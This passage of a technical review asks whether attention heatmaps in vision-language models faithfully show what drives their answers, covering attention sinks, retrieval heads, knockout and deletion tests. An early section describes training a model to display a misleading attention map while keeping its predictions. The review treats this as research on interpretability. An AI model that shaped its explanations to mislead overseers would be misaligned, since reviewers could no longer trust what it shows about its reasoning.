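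The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a model could often have made the same prediction with a very different map, so the map is not *the* reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights a model learns in training are not random, but they also advise against treating attention as the "one true, faithful" account of how a model links its input to its output.

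### Training a model to show a misleading map

To produce the misleading model, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM to copy the predictions of the first while moving its attention away. For each text, the training minimised

difference between the predictions − *λ* · difference between the attention weights

where a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on changing the map. Unlike the earlier search, this produces one set of model parameters that has to work for every text.

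On film reviews, with *λ* = 0.001, the second model's F1 was about the same as the original's (0.905 compared with 0.902), even though its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. For diabetes, a similar change in attention lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, so a misleading map is harder to produce when a few words provide most of the evidence.

In the simple network, the misleading weights for film reviews did worse than equal weights (0.700 against 0.863). They highlight words that reveal little about the verdict by themselves. Yet the model with misleading weights classified the reviews as accurately as before, so information from more useful words must have reached the highlighted positions through the BiLSTM. Its attention map would therefore mislead readers about which words it relied on.

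An image encoder also mixes information between positions, so a developer could try the same kind of training on a VQA model. A convincing map is therefore weak evidence about a model if its developer had a reason to shape the map.

Training can also improve the fit between an attention map and an explanation mainly by changing the explanation. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B for attending to the objects it mentioned in its reasoning, as measured in two heads of one layer. After training, the model's reasoning was about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. When the old and new models were given identical reasoning texts, the two heads put 46.2% of their image attention on the mentioned regions in both models, and the share across all heads in that layer rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%.

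This result shows that agreement between text and map can improve without a change in attention. The result is not deceptive in itself, and average accuracy on 25 benchmarks was slightly higher with the attention reward than after the same training without it (64.3% against 63.5%).

### Image tokens that attract attention whatever the question

The text models in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer. A VLM has many layers and heads, and a map averaged over them can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. One cause is the attention sink. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured sinks in ten VLMs using V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box around the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would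 get if the image attention were split equally among all image tokens.

| Model | Sinks per image | Attention compared with an equal share | Share of image attention held by sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 1,259 times | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.7 | 163 times | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 342 times | 24% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.4 | 93 times | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 2,093 times | 76% |
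| Gemma-4-12B | 4.4 | 205 times | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2.6 | 488 times | 81% |

These figures describe the worst case because they come from the layer where sinks were strongest in each model. Still, in that layer of Pixtral, a single token could receive three quarters of the image attention, and that token was never on the object.

The sinks seem to come from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and only the second has strong sinks. Language models already have sinks among their text tokens. A text sink has a key vector that attracts almost any query, regardless of what the token means. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction. They measured this with

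similarity = (*kⱼ* − *k̄*) · (*kₜ* − *k̄*) / (‖*kⱼ* − *k̄*‖ ‖*kₜ* − *k̄*‖)

where *kⱼ* is the key of the image token, *kₜ* is the key of the text sink and *k̄* is the average key of the image tokens. In all seven models with strong sinks, this number separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Kang, Kim and colleagues had identified sinks in 2025 by unusually large values in a token's hidden state. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that the size of the hidden state worked in some model families but gave an AUROC of only 0.25 in the worst case.

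They also showed that the key's direction causes the effect. When they removed this direction from the sinks' keys in four models, the sinks no longer received any attention. When they gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91–97% of the image attention. A random key of the same length attracted at most 9%.

### What happens to the answer without the sinks

In another experiment, Zhang, Martin and colleagues weakened the attention sinks in every layer and had the models answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest share of attention on any image token fell from 25% to 4%. The most attended token was on the object in question in 47% of images, up from none before the change. Accuracy stayed at 73%, and 99% of the answers did not change.

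In the other three models of this type, too, the maps changed sharply but accuracy changed by at most three points. The sinks held 29–77% of the image attention in their strongest layer but supplied only 3–16% of the attention output, because their value vectors were small.

The freed attention went back to the text sink, and attention on the object stayed about the same. The object became the brightest spot only because the sinks no longer had more attention than it did. Min-max rescaling makes the difference look larger. A patch with 4% of the image attention gets a colour value of about 0.16 and looks almost blank when the strongest token has 25%, but the same patch is full red when the strongest token has 4%.

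Zhang, Martin and colleagues also moved the freed attention to the rest of the image. This raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times but did not improve accuracy. So in these models, the sinks had not been lowering accuracy by drawing attention away from the object.

Some sinks do matter, though. Most layers of the Gemma-4 models attend only to nearby tokens, so question tokens often cannot attend to the text sink, and image tokens serve as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and supply much of their layers' output. The same change altered 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers, even though the sinks kept most of their attention. It also lowered accuracy by seven points in Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks.

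Cleaner attention maps help programs that use them. Zhang, Martin and colleagues had models zoom in on the most attended part of the image when the models became uncertain. When Qwen3-VL-8B zoomed in on images from the V\* benchmark, its crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and 10% with the cleaned map.

Sinks may also help explain why the shape of a map is such a weak sign of whether an answer is right. If four tokens hold two thirds of the attention, a map's entropy mostly reflects those tokens. Mann and colleagues used other models, so testing this explanation would require repeating their analysis with cleaned maps.

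### Extra attention along the border

Averaged maps also have a geometric bias. Berger and colleagues recorded the attention of four VLMs on 1,800 pairs of images and questions. For any set of patches, they calculated

enrichment = share of image attention / share of image patches

so a value of 1 means that the set gets exactly its proportional share. They compared the outermost ring of patches with everything inside it, and did the same for boxes that people had drawn around the evidence for each answer.

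| Source | Highest single patch | Border | Inside the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 7.79 (top right) | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.64 (top left) | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 3.86 (top right) | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.29 (bottom left) | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 1.87 (not on the border) | 0.53 | 1.14 |

All four models give the border more than its share of attention, while the evidence tends to be nearer the centre. The overall excess is modest. On a 24 × 24 grid, the border has 92 of the 576 patches, or 16%. An enrichment of 1.2 would give it 19% of the attention, and 1.5 would give it 24%. The corners stand out much more, and a viewer would notice them most on a heatmap.

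The corner value of 6.64 for Qwen3-VL-8B is much smaller than the 1,259 in the table of sinks, but the two were measured differently. The sink figure comes from one layer and is measured at the sinks' locations in each image. For the corner value, Berger and colleagues averaged each position over all the images, so a sink whose location varies between images would largely disappear from their result. Some of the corner attention probably comes from sinks, but their study doesn't separate that part from the rest.

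Shifting attention towards the middle does not seem to help by itself. When Berger and colleagues rewarded the model for attending to a fixed central rectangle, it scored 63.4% on average, almost the same as without any attention reward. High attention in a corner of the image is therefore a reason to distrust the map, but not necessarily the answer.

### A few heads that find the evidence

If averaging produces misleading maps, a natural response is to look for the heads that carry the visual evidence. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* did this with a task that has a clear target. The model reads a phrase such as a description of a person in a photograph and must output the coordinates of a box around what the phrase describes. Each head's score is

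score = average over output tokens *t* of Σⱼ *α*(*t*, *j*)

where *α*(*t*, *j*) is the weight from output token *t* to image token *j*, and the sum covers the image tokens inside the correct box. The researchers averaged the scores over many examples and called the top heads visual retrieval heads.

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right place, so researchers tested whether the answer depends on these heads by masking the top 20, about 2% of the total. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then found the right box in only about 7% of cases, compared with 86% when they masked 20 random heads. It usually still answered with a box, but in the wrong place. The results were similar in all eleven VLMs they tested.

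The same heads also mattered for VQA. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | No masking | 20 random heads masked | 20 retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | Attributes such as colour | 74.8% | 74.3% | 51.0% |
| Spatial457 | Spatial relations | 78.2% | 76.4% | 36.9% |
| CV-Bench | General visual tasks | 87.6% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| CountBenchQA | Counting | 88.4% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
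| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 66.5% | 69.4% | 43.0% |

Across four models and seven benchmarks, masking the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 9 to 41 points. The models still wrote fluently. In one example, a model correctly described a utility bike with a purple frame, but after masking it answered that the bike was "not clearly visible in the image".

Researchers needed only five to ten examples with correct boxes to find nearly the same set of heads as they found with 200. These heads also seem to belong to the language model, as the sinks do. Researchers found the top heads in one VLM and masked the heads at the same positions in another VLM built on the same language model. In LLaVA-NeXT, this reduced box accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%.

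Using output tokens in the score was important, because masking heads that attended to the correct box from the *question* tokens had much less effect. An attention map drawn from the question tokens may therefore miss the heads that matter most while the model is answering.

Masking is much stronger evidence than a heatmap that the model needs these heads, but it doesn't show what information they pass on. Accuracy on counting remained at 74.5%, so much of what the model needed for those questions must have come from elsewhere. A model can also give a wrong answer when its retrieval heads are working normally, since it can find the Audi logo and still miscount the circles.

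### Blocking a connection

Attention knockout tests a more specific claim by blocking the connection from one position to another. A researcher sets that connection's score to minus infinity before softmax, which makes its weight 0. The other weights grow so that the total is still 1. If the model's score for a word then falls, the connection had been raising that score, and if it rises, the connection had been lowering it.

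A VLM with 1,024 heads and 576 image tokens has far too many connections to block one by one. Wahba and colleagues therefore estimate the result from the weights and gradients of a single run. For a set of tokens *R*, the estimated drop in the word's score is

drop ≈ Σⱼ *Aⱼ*(*Gⱼ* − *Ḡ*) / (1 − Σⱼ *Aⱼ*)

Both sums cover the tokens in *R*. *Aⱼ* is the weight on token *j*, and *Gⱼ* is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight. *Ḡ* is the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by attention. Subtracting *Ḡ* accounts for blocked attention moving to other tokens, and the denominator accounts for how much the remaining weights grow.

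For example, a head might have three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and gradients of 2, 0 and 1. The average gradient is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. For the first token, the formula gives a drop in the score of 0.5 × (2 − 1.3) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. For the second, it gives 0.2 × (0 − 1.3) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.325. This drop is negative, so blocking the second token raises the score.

The table checks the formula by computing the new weights directly. The calculation assumes that the score is the sum of each weight times its gradient, which makes the formula exact.

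| Blocked token | New weights | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 1.30 | |
| First | 0, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.70 |
| Second | 0.63, 0, 0.38 | 1.63 | +0.33 |
| Third | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 1.43 | +0.13 |

The third token has a weight of 0.3 and a positive gradient, so a map that multiplies weights by gradients would highlight it. But blocking it raises the score, because its weight moves to other tokens that, on average, support the word more strongly.

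If the weights stay the same but the gradients change to 0, 2 and 1, the weighted average gradient is 0.7, and blocking the first token raises the word's score by 0.7. The heatmap is unchanged, with its brightest spot still on that token. A weight alone therefore cannot show whether a region helped the answer.

The denominator matters when one token has most of the attention weight. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and gradients of 2 and 0, the numerator for the first token is only 0.095. Dividing by the denominator, 0.05, gives 1.9, which correctly matches the drop in the score from 1.9 to 0 when that token is removed.

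### Heads with large weights and heads with large effects

WISH, the method of Wahba and colleagues, ranks heads by this estimate. For each head, it includes only the image tokens whose contribution, *Aⱼ*(*Gⱼ* − *Ḡ*), is positive. It measures the word's score at the head's layer by converting that layer's hidden state directly into words. For the typical word, the ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.999 with real knockouts measured at the same layer. The effect on the final answer could still differ, because later layers can strengthen or cancel what one head adds.

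The researchers therefore also blocked the selected heads from attending to the image and measured the word's output probability. The words named objects in captions that six VLMs had written. On one dataset, blocking these heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model, which corresponds to multiplying the word's probability by 0.59 to 0.17. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

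They then compared WISH with other ways of choosing the heads. The best alternative, which ranks heads by the size of their image and text gradients, had about two thirds of WISH's effect. Heads chosen for attending most to the image, or most to the correct object, had at most 37% of it. The test favours WISH somewhat, because WISH selects heads by estimating the kind of effect that the test measures. Even so, strong attention to the right object is a poor way to find the heads that most influence a word.

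This is compatible with the results on retrieval heads, which researchers found by their attention to the right object, because the two studies made different comparisons. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* averaged over many examples and showed that retrieval heads matter far more than random ones. Wahba and colleagues chose heads separately for each word and showed that estimated effects identify influential heads better than attention does. Attention to the correct region can therefore be a useful first filter even if it is not a good measure of influence.

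### Using knockout on a wrong answer

Knockout could show which parts of an attention map support a wrong answer. In the earlier example with two signs, after the attention was moved, the stop sign (content +2) had a weight of 0.22 and the street sign (content −3) had a weight of 0.61. The total was −1.38, so the model answered "one way".

Blocking the street sign raises the total to about +1.2 and changes the answer to "stop". Blocking the stop sign lowers the total to about −2.4, so the model favors "one way" even more strongly. Both signs are visible on the heatmap, but only the street sign supports the wrong answer, and it outweighs the stop sign's support for the right one.

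Knockout shows which attention weights the model's answer to the altered image depends on. It also works for ordinary errors, where there is no clean version of the image to compare. Swapping in the weights from the clean image instead tests whether the attack needed to shift attention.

Blocking attention to a sink can be misleading because the freed attention moves elsewhere. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a sink, where the gradient is 0, and 0.4 to an object, where the gradient is 2. Blocking the sink sends all the head's attention to the object and raises the score from 0.8 to 2. The sink would seem to have strongly lowered the word's score, although it contributed nothing. If the head also attends to a text sink, much of the freed attention goes there and the effect is smaller. Zhang, Martin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by changing the sink's key, which let the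 attention it had received return to the text sink.

A knockout at the position that generates the answer can also miss image information that arrived through the question tokens. An answer that depends on a sign may therefore stay the same when only the direct connection to the sign is blocked. To stop the information from arriving indirectly, a researcher has to either block the earlier connections between the sign and the question tokens as well, or remove the sign from the image.

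## Removing the highlighted region to test whether a map is faithful

Removing the sign from the image prevents it from affecting the answer through any part of the model, and doesn't require access to the model's weights. The deletion test does the same with the region a map highlights. If the map is faithful, covering that region should change the answer more often than covering a random region of the same size.

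### Highlighted regions and random regions

The test needs random regions for comparison because covering any part of a picture can change an answer. The covered part may happen to contain the evidence, or a grey block in the middle of a street may confuse the model. Suppose 20 of 100 correct answers change when a researcher covers the highlighted regions. If 18 also change when random regions are covered, the map is hardly better than chance at locating the evidence. If only 3 do, the highlighted regions clearly matter to the model's answers.

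*AnswerMap* uses this test to compare several kinds of map on Qwen3-VL-4B. It takes questions from TextVQA, where the answer is text in the picture, and GQA, which asks about objects and relations, and keeps only those the model answered correctly with the full image. It then reduces each map to an 8 × 8 grid, paints the eight highest-valued cells grey in the image, which hides 12.5% of it, and asks the question again. The table shows how many of the correct answers changed.

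| Source of the covered region | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Token activation map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Gradient-weighted map | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| *AnswerMap*'s own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |

Attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers to estimate how information flows through them. A token activation map measures how strongly each image token supports a word in the answer. Occlusion covers one grid cell at a time and records how much the output changes.

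On TextVQA, covering the region with the most attention changed the answer more than twice as often as covering a random region, but over four fifths of the answers stayed the same. On GQA, attention did no better than chance. The gradient-weighted map from the same model did much better on both datasets, so the answers depended on particular regions that the attention map often failed to highlight. Blurring the TextVQA regions instead of painting them grey gave almost the same results.

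*AnswerMap* also reports results for random regions that avoid everything the maps highlighted. Covering these changed only 3.3% of TextVQA answers, while covering the regions highlighted by attention changed almost six times as many. This control exaggerates attention's advantage over chance because such regions are bound to be mostly background, so the ordinary random region is the fairer comparison.

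Neither control necessarily covers cells in the same arrangement as the map's region. Eight adjacent cells can hide a whole word, while eight scattered ones may leave most of it readable. A stricter control would move the map's region to another part of the picture without changing its shape. The researchers also chose the "best" attention layer by how well it located described objects, so a different layer might have done better on the deletion test.

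### A small drop, a large drop and a favourable report

Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points. They reported no result for hiding random patches, although they used random controls when they switched off neurons. Their significance test shows that the drop is not zero, but not that the attended patches matter more than others. In *AnswerMap*, covering a random 12.5% of the image changed 8.2% of correct TextVQA answers, so much of the drop that Mann and colleagues found might also occur if a random 30% were hidden.

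Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, did hide random regions for comparison, and they report a far larger effect. Their model answered 83.8% of questions correctly on V\*, the benchmark about small details in large images. Accuracy fell to 77.7% when they hid random regions and to 36.5% when they hid the same number of highlighted regions.

The map in this test comes from a separate module that Zhu and colleagues added to search the image, not from the language model's own attention heads. The language model first writes down something to check. The module then attends to the parts of the image that bear on this statement and passes 32 vectors back to the language model, which continues its reasoning. During training, a correct answer earned a larger reward if the module's attention resembled a map from another model that matches images with text. Training therefore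 directly rewarded the module for attending to whatever the statement described.

The 47-point drop shows that the module locates the evidence, but not that the answer depended on what the module passed on. The language model also receives the ordinary image, so covering a small object hides it from both the module and the language model. A map drawn by a person who knew which object the question was about could pass the same test without playing any part in the answer.

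In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) also report a favourable result, for charts. They combined the attention on the image across all heads and layers for each token of an answer, and report that a deletion metric validated the maps as faithful. Charts may suit attention maps better than photographs do, because the height of a bar appears in one place and a model can rarely guess it from the wording of the question.

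### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap*'s own map uses no attention weights. The method cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips and shows the model one strip at a time, without the rest of the picture. For each strip, it asks whether a quoted text is present and tells the model to answer "Yes" or "No". The quoted text can be a description, such as "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", or a question from a VQA dataset. The method then compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

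strip score = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

cell score = score of its row × score of its column

Suppose an image has three rows with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and three columns with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The top left cell scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The cell below it scores 0.16 and the top middle cell 0.09, so the map has one bright spot in the top left corner.

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 questions, while occlusion takes 65 runs of the model. The two methods also measure different things. If a bus shows its number on the front and on the side, covering one number leaves the other visible, so occlusion may give both places a low score. But a strip that contains only one of the numbers is still enough for a "Yes".

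Multiplying row scores by column scores creates false bright spots when there are two matching objects. If one stop sign is in the top left corner and another is in the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all score highly, so the map also highlights the two empty corners. Very thin strips show too little for the model to recognise anything. The method works best with a few wide strips, or with two grids combined, such as 3 × 3 and 5 × 5.

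*AnswerMap*'s lead over occlusion is also less certain than it appears in the table. On TextVQA, removing its region changed 4.6 percentage points more answers than removing occlusion's in Qwen3-VL-4B, but the lead was at most 0.8 points in three larger models. The main advantage of asking about strips may therefore be that it finds the same regions with less computation.

The method needs only the probabilities of the first word of the reply, so it works on some commercial models whose attention outsiders cannot read. The researchers used it on GPT-6-sol through the public interface. With 16 questions about "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", the map covered two trucks in the same rows, but it narrowed to the right one with 58 questions on several grids. These are individual examples, not deletion tests, and a company can block the method by withholding the probabilities. The deletion test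 needs even less access, because anyone who can upload an edited picture and read the new answer can run it.

*AnswerMap* argues that its method guarantees reliance on the image, since only the content of the strips could make one score higher than another. This guarantee applies only to the map, and the answer may still come from the language prior. In the paper's own results, the map's highest value was no better than chance at predicting whether the model had needed the image to answer (AUROC 0.49).

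### Comparing the map with where the model points

*AnswerMap* also includes a test that doesn't cover any part of the image. The researchers gave the model a description of an object, asked for the object's coordinates and checked whether the map was bright at that point. The score is the probability that the cell containing the point is brighter than a random cell, so chance is 0.5.

On one set of 800 descriptions, the strip method scored 0.82, the gradient-weighted map 0.66 and occlusion 0.65. Attention scored 0.38 even at its best layer, which *AnswerMap* attributes to attention sinks, but it reached 0.63 in another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Control maps built from a blank image and from an unrelated picture scored 0.50 and 0.48, so the agreement does come from the right picture.

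Agreement between a map and the place a model points to is weaker evidence that the map is faithful than a deletion test. Pointing to an object and saying which strips contain it are similar tasks, so a model that recognises the object will tend to do both consistently, but it may have reached its VQA answer in another way. Models also sometimes point to the wrong place. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, pointed to the correct region for only 46.7% of the descriptions, while the centre of its strip map fell inside the correct region for 57.7%.

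### When the question alone is enough

A deletion test can give a bad score to a map that highlights the right object. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They used a box that a person had drawn around the evidence as the ideal map. Removing that region hardly reduced the model's confidence, because the text alone was enough to support the answer.

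In the extreme case, the model is fully confident whatever the image contains, so even an ideal map gets the worst possible deletion score. Researchers often also run an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and reveals the highlighted parts. For this model, every map gets a perfect insertion score, including a random one.

Whether the box around the racket is a faithful map depends on what the model did. If the model ignored the picture, the map deserves its bad score on the deletion test. If it recognised the racket but would have said "yes" anyway, the map reflects part of how it reached the answer, and the bad score is misleading. The answer stays "yes" in both cases when the racket is covered. For many questions, an edit that contradicts the likely guess can distinguish the two cases. If someone paints a stop sign blue and the answer to "What colour is the sign?" changes from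 "red" to "blue", the model was using the picture.

*AnswerMap* deals with the problem more simply by checking which answers stay the same when the whole image is covered. On TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B needed the image to answer, covering the region from the strip method changed 57.4% of the answers, compared with 22.0% on the other questions.

The 22.0% is odd because these answers had not changed when the entire picture was removed. Covering part of a picture can evidently do more harm than removing all of it. Without a picture, the model may guess correctly, but when the correct word is hidden and others are still visible, it may read one of those instead. Some of the changes in a deletion test therefore come from misleading content left in the picture, not just from missing evidence.

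### A score for image and question together

Ky and colleagues propose a score that measures whether the model needs the image and the question together. It requires a method that ranks both image patches and words. They remove the top-ranked parts of the image, the top-ranked parts of the question, and then both:

score = *f*(both removed) − *f*(image part removed) − *f*(question part removed) + *f*(nothing removed)

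Here *f* is the model's confidence in its original answer. In each case in the table, the model starts with a confidence of 0.9.

| Case | Image part removed | Question part removed | Both removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both parts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Each part adds some confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| The map misses the important parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

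In the top row, losing either part lowers the confidence as much as losing both, so the parts work only as a pair. In the third row, each part can replace the other. An ordinary deletion test on the image would leave the confidence at 0.9 in both the third and fourth rows, but the new score differs between them.

However, it does not fix the good map's low score. When either part is enough, a method that correctly finds both gets −0.8, and a method that finds neither gets 0. Methods score well by finding parts that the model needs together, which is not the same as being faithful. Ky and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing three benchmarks whose designers had tried to prevent models from answering from the text alone.

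The score was calculated while removing more and more of the input, then again while adding parts to an empty input, and the results were averaged. The comparison covered eight methods and a random ranking on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. AttnLRP, which passes relevance backward from the answer through the attention layers, had the highest average score at 0.102, followed by attention rollout at 0.101. Two methods designed specifically for VLMs, including the token activation map, scored 0.081.

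An attention-based method ranked first, but a random ranking scored 0.073, more than two thirds of the best result. The scores also varied widely between questions, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14. Neither of the top two methods produces the raw attention map that people usually see, and the score depends on how well a method ranks the words, not only on how well it maps the image.

Ky and colleagues also ranked the methods separately by their image maps and by their word rankings. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of −0.06, which they take as evidence that tests of a single kind of input are unreliable. The low correlation doesn't establish this, because a method could be good at finding image regions and poor at finding words, and the two rankings would then differ even if both tests worked perfectly.

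### Finding the evidence before judging the map

Another way round the problem is to establish what the answer depends on before looking at any map. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this with X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings. For each of six open VLMs, they selected questions such as "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" in three steps:

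1. Keep the question if the model answers it correctly.
2. Use an image editor to remove the finding from inside the box, and keep the question if the answer changes.
3. Edit the image outside the box instead, and keep the question if the answer stays the same.

This left 3,940 cases, counted separately for each model and for answers with and without written reasoning. These answers changed when only the picture changed, so the language prior cannot explain them. The edited region also looks like ordinary tissue, so an unfamiliar grey block cannot have caused the change.

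Xiong and colleagues then checked whether 11 existing methods highlighted the verified box. The table gives precision for answers without written reasoning, with one column for each of three collections of X-rays. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the box.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
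| Attention rollout | 13% | 2% | 9% |
| Attention heads | 48% | 11% | 31% |
| Occlusion | 60% | 22% | 44% |
| MedFocus | 65% | 16% | 41% |

The row for gradient-weighted attention gives a baseline for the others. Its highlighted area contained the whole box in nearly every case, apparently because it covered almost the whole X-ray. Its precision is therefore roughly the share of the image that the box occupies, which is also the precision to expect from a random spot. Attention heads were somewhat more precise than that on all three collections, and rollout was much less precise. Occlusion was more precise than both attention heads and rollout.

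MedFocus, the method Xiong and colleagues propose, outlines anatomical regions such as the heart and the left lung, blanks out each one and selects the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It beat every other method on overall overlap with the box, but its lead was large on ImaGenome (54% against 39% for the next best) and small on VinDr-CXR (15% against 14%). MedFocus takes its list of anatomical regions from ImaGenome, which probably helps it on that dataset.

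In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided each X-ray into a grid of up to 16 × 16 patches, covered one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the map of these effects with raw attention. If attention were faithful, covering patches with more attention should have larger effects.

The rank correlation between attention to a patch and the effect of covering it was −0.10 for the medical model MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B on one collection, and +0.06 for MedGemma on another. All three values are close to zero, so attention was practically unrelated to the effect. Part of the reason may be that covering one patch in 256 leaves most of a large finding visible, so many effects are tiny.

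LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a positive correlation of 0.14 between its attention and the effect of removing image regions. But those effects were tiny, since the model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. A positive correlation is therefore not reassuring unless the image also affects the answer.

The contrast between VLMs and ordinary X-ray classifiers is less clear than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest. They checked their methods on two such classifiers and say that these pass where the VLMs fail. But one classifier's map had only 21% of its total weight inside the radiologists' outlines, while the VLM maps had at most 22%. In an insertion test, the same classifier beat a random ordering by 0.024, which is no larger than the biggest difference, in either direction, between a VLM and a random ordering.

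### Why the results differ

The table compares the results for attention. It leaves out the study by Mann and colleagues, which has no random control for patches.

| Study | Source of the map | Questions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | One attention layer | Text in pictures | Changed answers | Better than random |
| *AnswerMap* | One attention layer | Objects and relations | Changed answers | No better than random |
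| Zhu and colleagues | Added search module | Small details | Loss of accuracy | Far better than random |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | All heads and layers | Charts | Deletion metric | Reported as faithful |
| Ky and colleagues | AttnLRP and rollout | Benchmarks meant to require the image | Joint effect of image and question | Best of the methods, a little above random |
| Xiong and colleagues | Attention heads | Findings in X-rays | Overlap with verified evidence | Somewhat better than chance |
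| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Average over heads and layers | Findings in X-rays | Correlation with the effect of each patch | Close to zero |

These studies use "attention" to mean very different things. In *AnswerMap*, removing the highlighted region changed between 9.5% and 36.8% of TextVQA answers, depending on how the researchers turned one model's internal values into a map. The top cells of a raw map can be mostly background because of sinks and the extra attention along the border that Berger and colleagues measured, and covering background changes little. Gradients help to remove these cells because the cells have little influence on the answer.

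Zhu and colleagues rewarded their module for attending to relevant regions, whereas an ordinary VLM is trained only to produce good text, so its attention weights can end up anywhere that doesn't harm the output. This is another reason why a favourable result for a model with a trained search module is weak evidence that ordinary models' heatmaps are faithful.

The type of question affects every map. The results in *AnswerMap* for answers that did and did not need the image imply that Qwen3-VL-4B needed it for about 89% of the TextVQA answers, but only about 66% of the GQA answers other than yes or no. This helps explain why all the percentages are lower on GQA, but not why attention fell to the level of a random region there while the gradient-weighted map stayed well above it. Attention may be better at locating text than objects. Liu and colleagues also used questions about text in pictures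 when they found that the deeper layers attend to the evidence.

Results can differ between image collections even for the same kind of question. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the regions that radiologists had boxed on chest X-rays and tested CheXagent, a VLM for such images. On one collection, covering the box had a much larger effect than covering a random region of the same size, but on the other the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A map that highlighted exactly what the radiologists did would not have done well in a deletion test on that second collection.

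The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On TextVQA, covering the region highlighted by a token activation map changed 33.2% of answers, compared with 9.5% for attention rollout. On Ky and colleagues' score, rollout came second among eight methods and the token activation map tied for last. The models differed, but the deletion test also measures whether the answer changes when an image region is covered, while the other score measures whether the image and words are needed in combination.

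The result also depends on how much of the image is removed. *Saliency-R1* tested maps for image descriptions by removing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels and measuring how far the probability of the original description fell. Its own map beat the next best by 5.5 percentage points at 5% removal, but by only 2.6 points at 30%. The differences shrink because, as more pixels are removed, most maps will have included the important part of the image.

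Averages also hide differences between individual inputs. According to *AnswerMap*, Xurui Song and colleagues (2026) found that the faithfulness of visual attention varies from one input to another, and that often no single attended region is necessary. With the bus that has two numbers, the model may attend to both, but either is enough, so covering one doesn't change the answer. Only covering both would show that the answer depends on them.

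An average of 18.8% could come from a minority of attention maps that highlight exactly what the answer needed and a majority that do not, so it does not measure how faithful any one map is. Judging a particular map requires testing it, ideally against many random regions so that one lucky choice does not determine the result.

### Deletion tests on wrong answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns correct answers. *AnswerMap*'s main test leaves out questions that the model got wrong, and so does the study by Xiong and colleagues, who explain that nobody can reliably establish the true evidence for an incorrect prediction. An expert's box shows where the right answer is, but a wrong answer may depend on something else. Measuring a loss of accuracy also fails to detect a change from one wrong answer to another, because accuracy stays the same.

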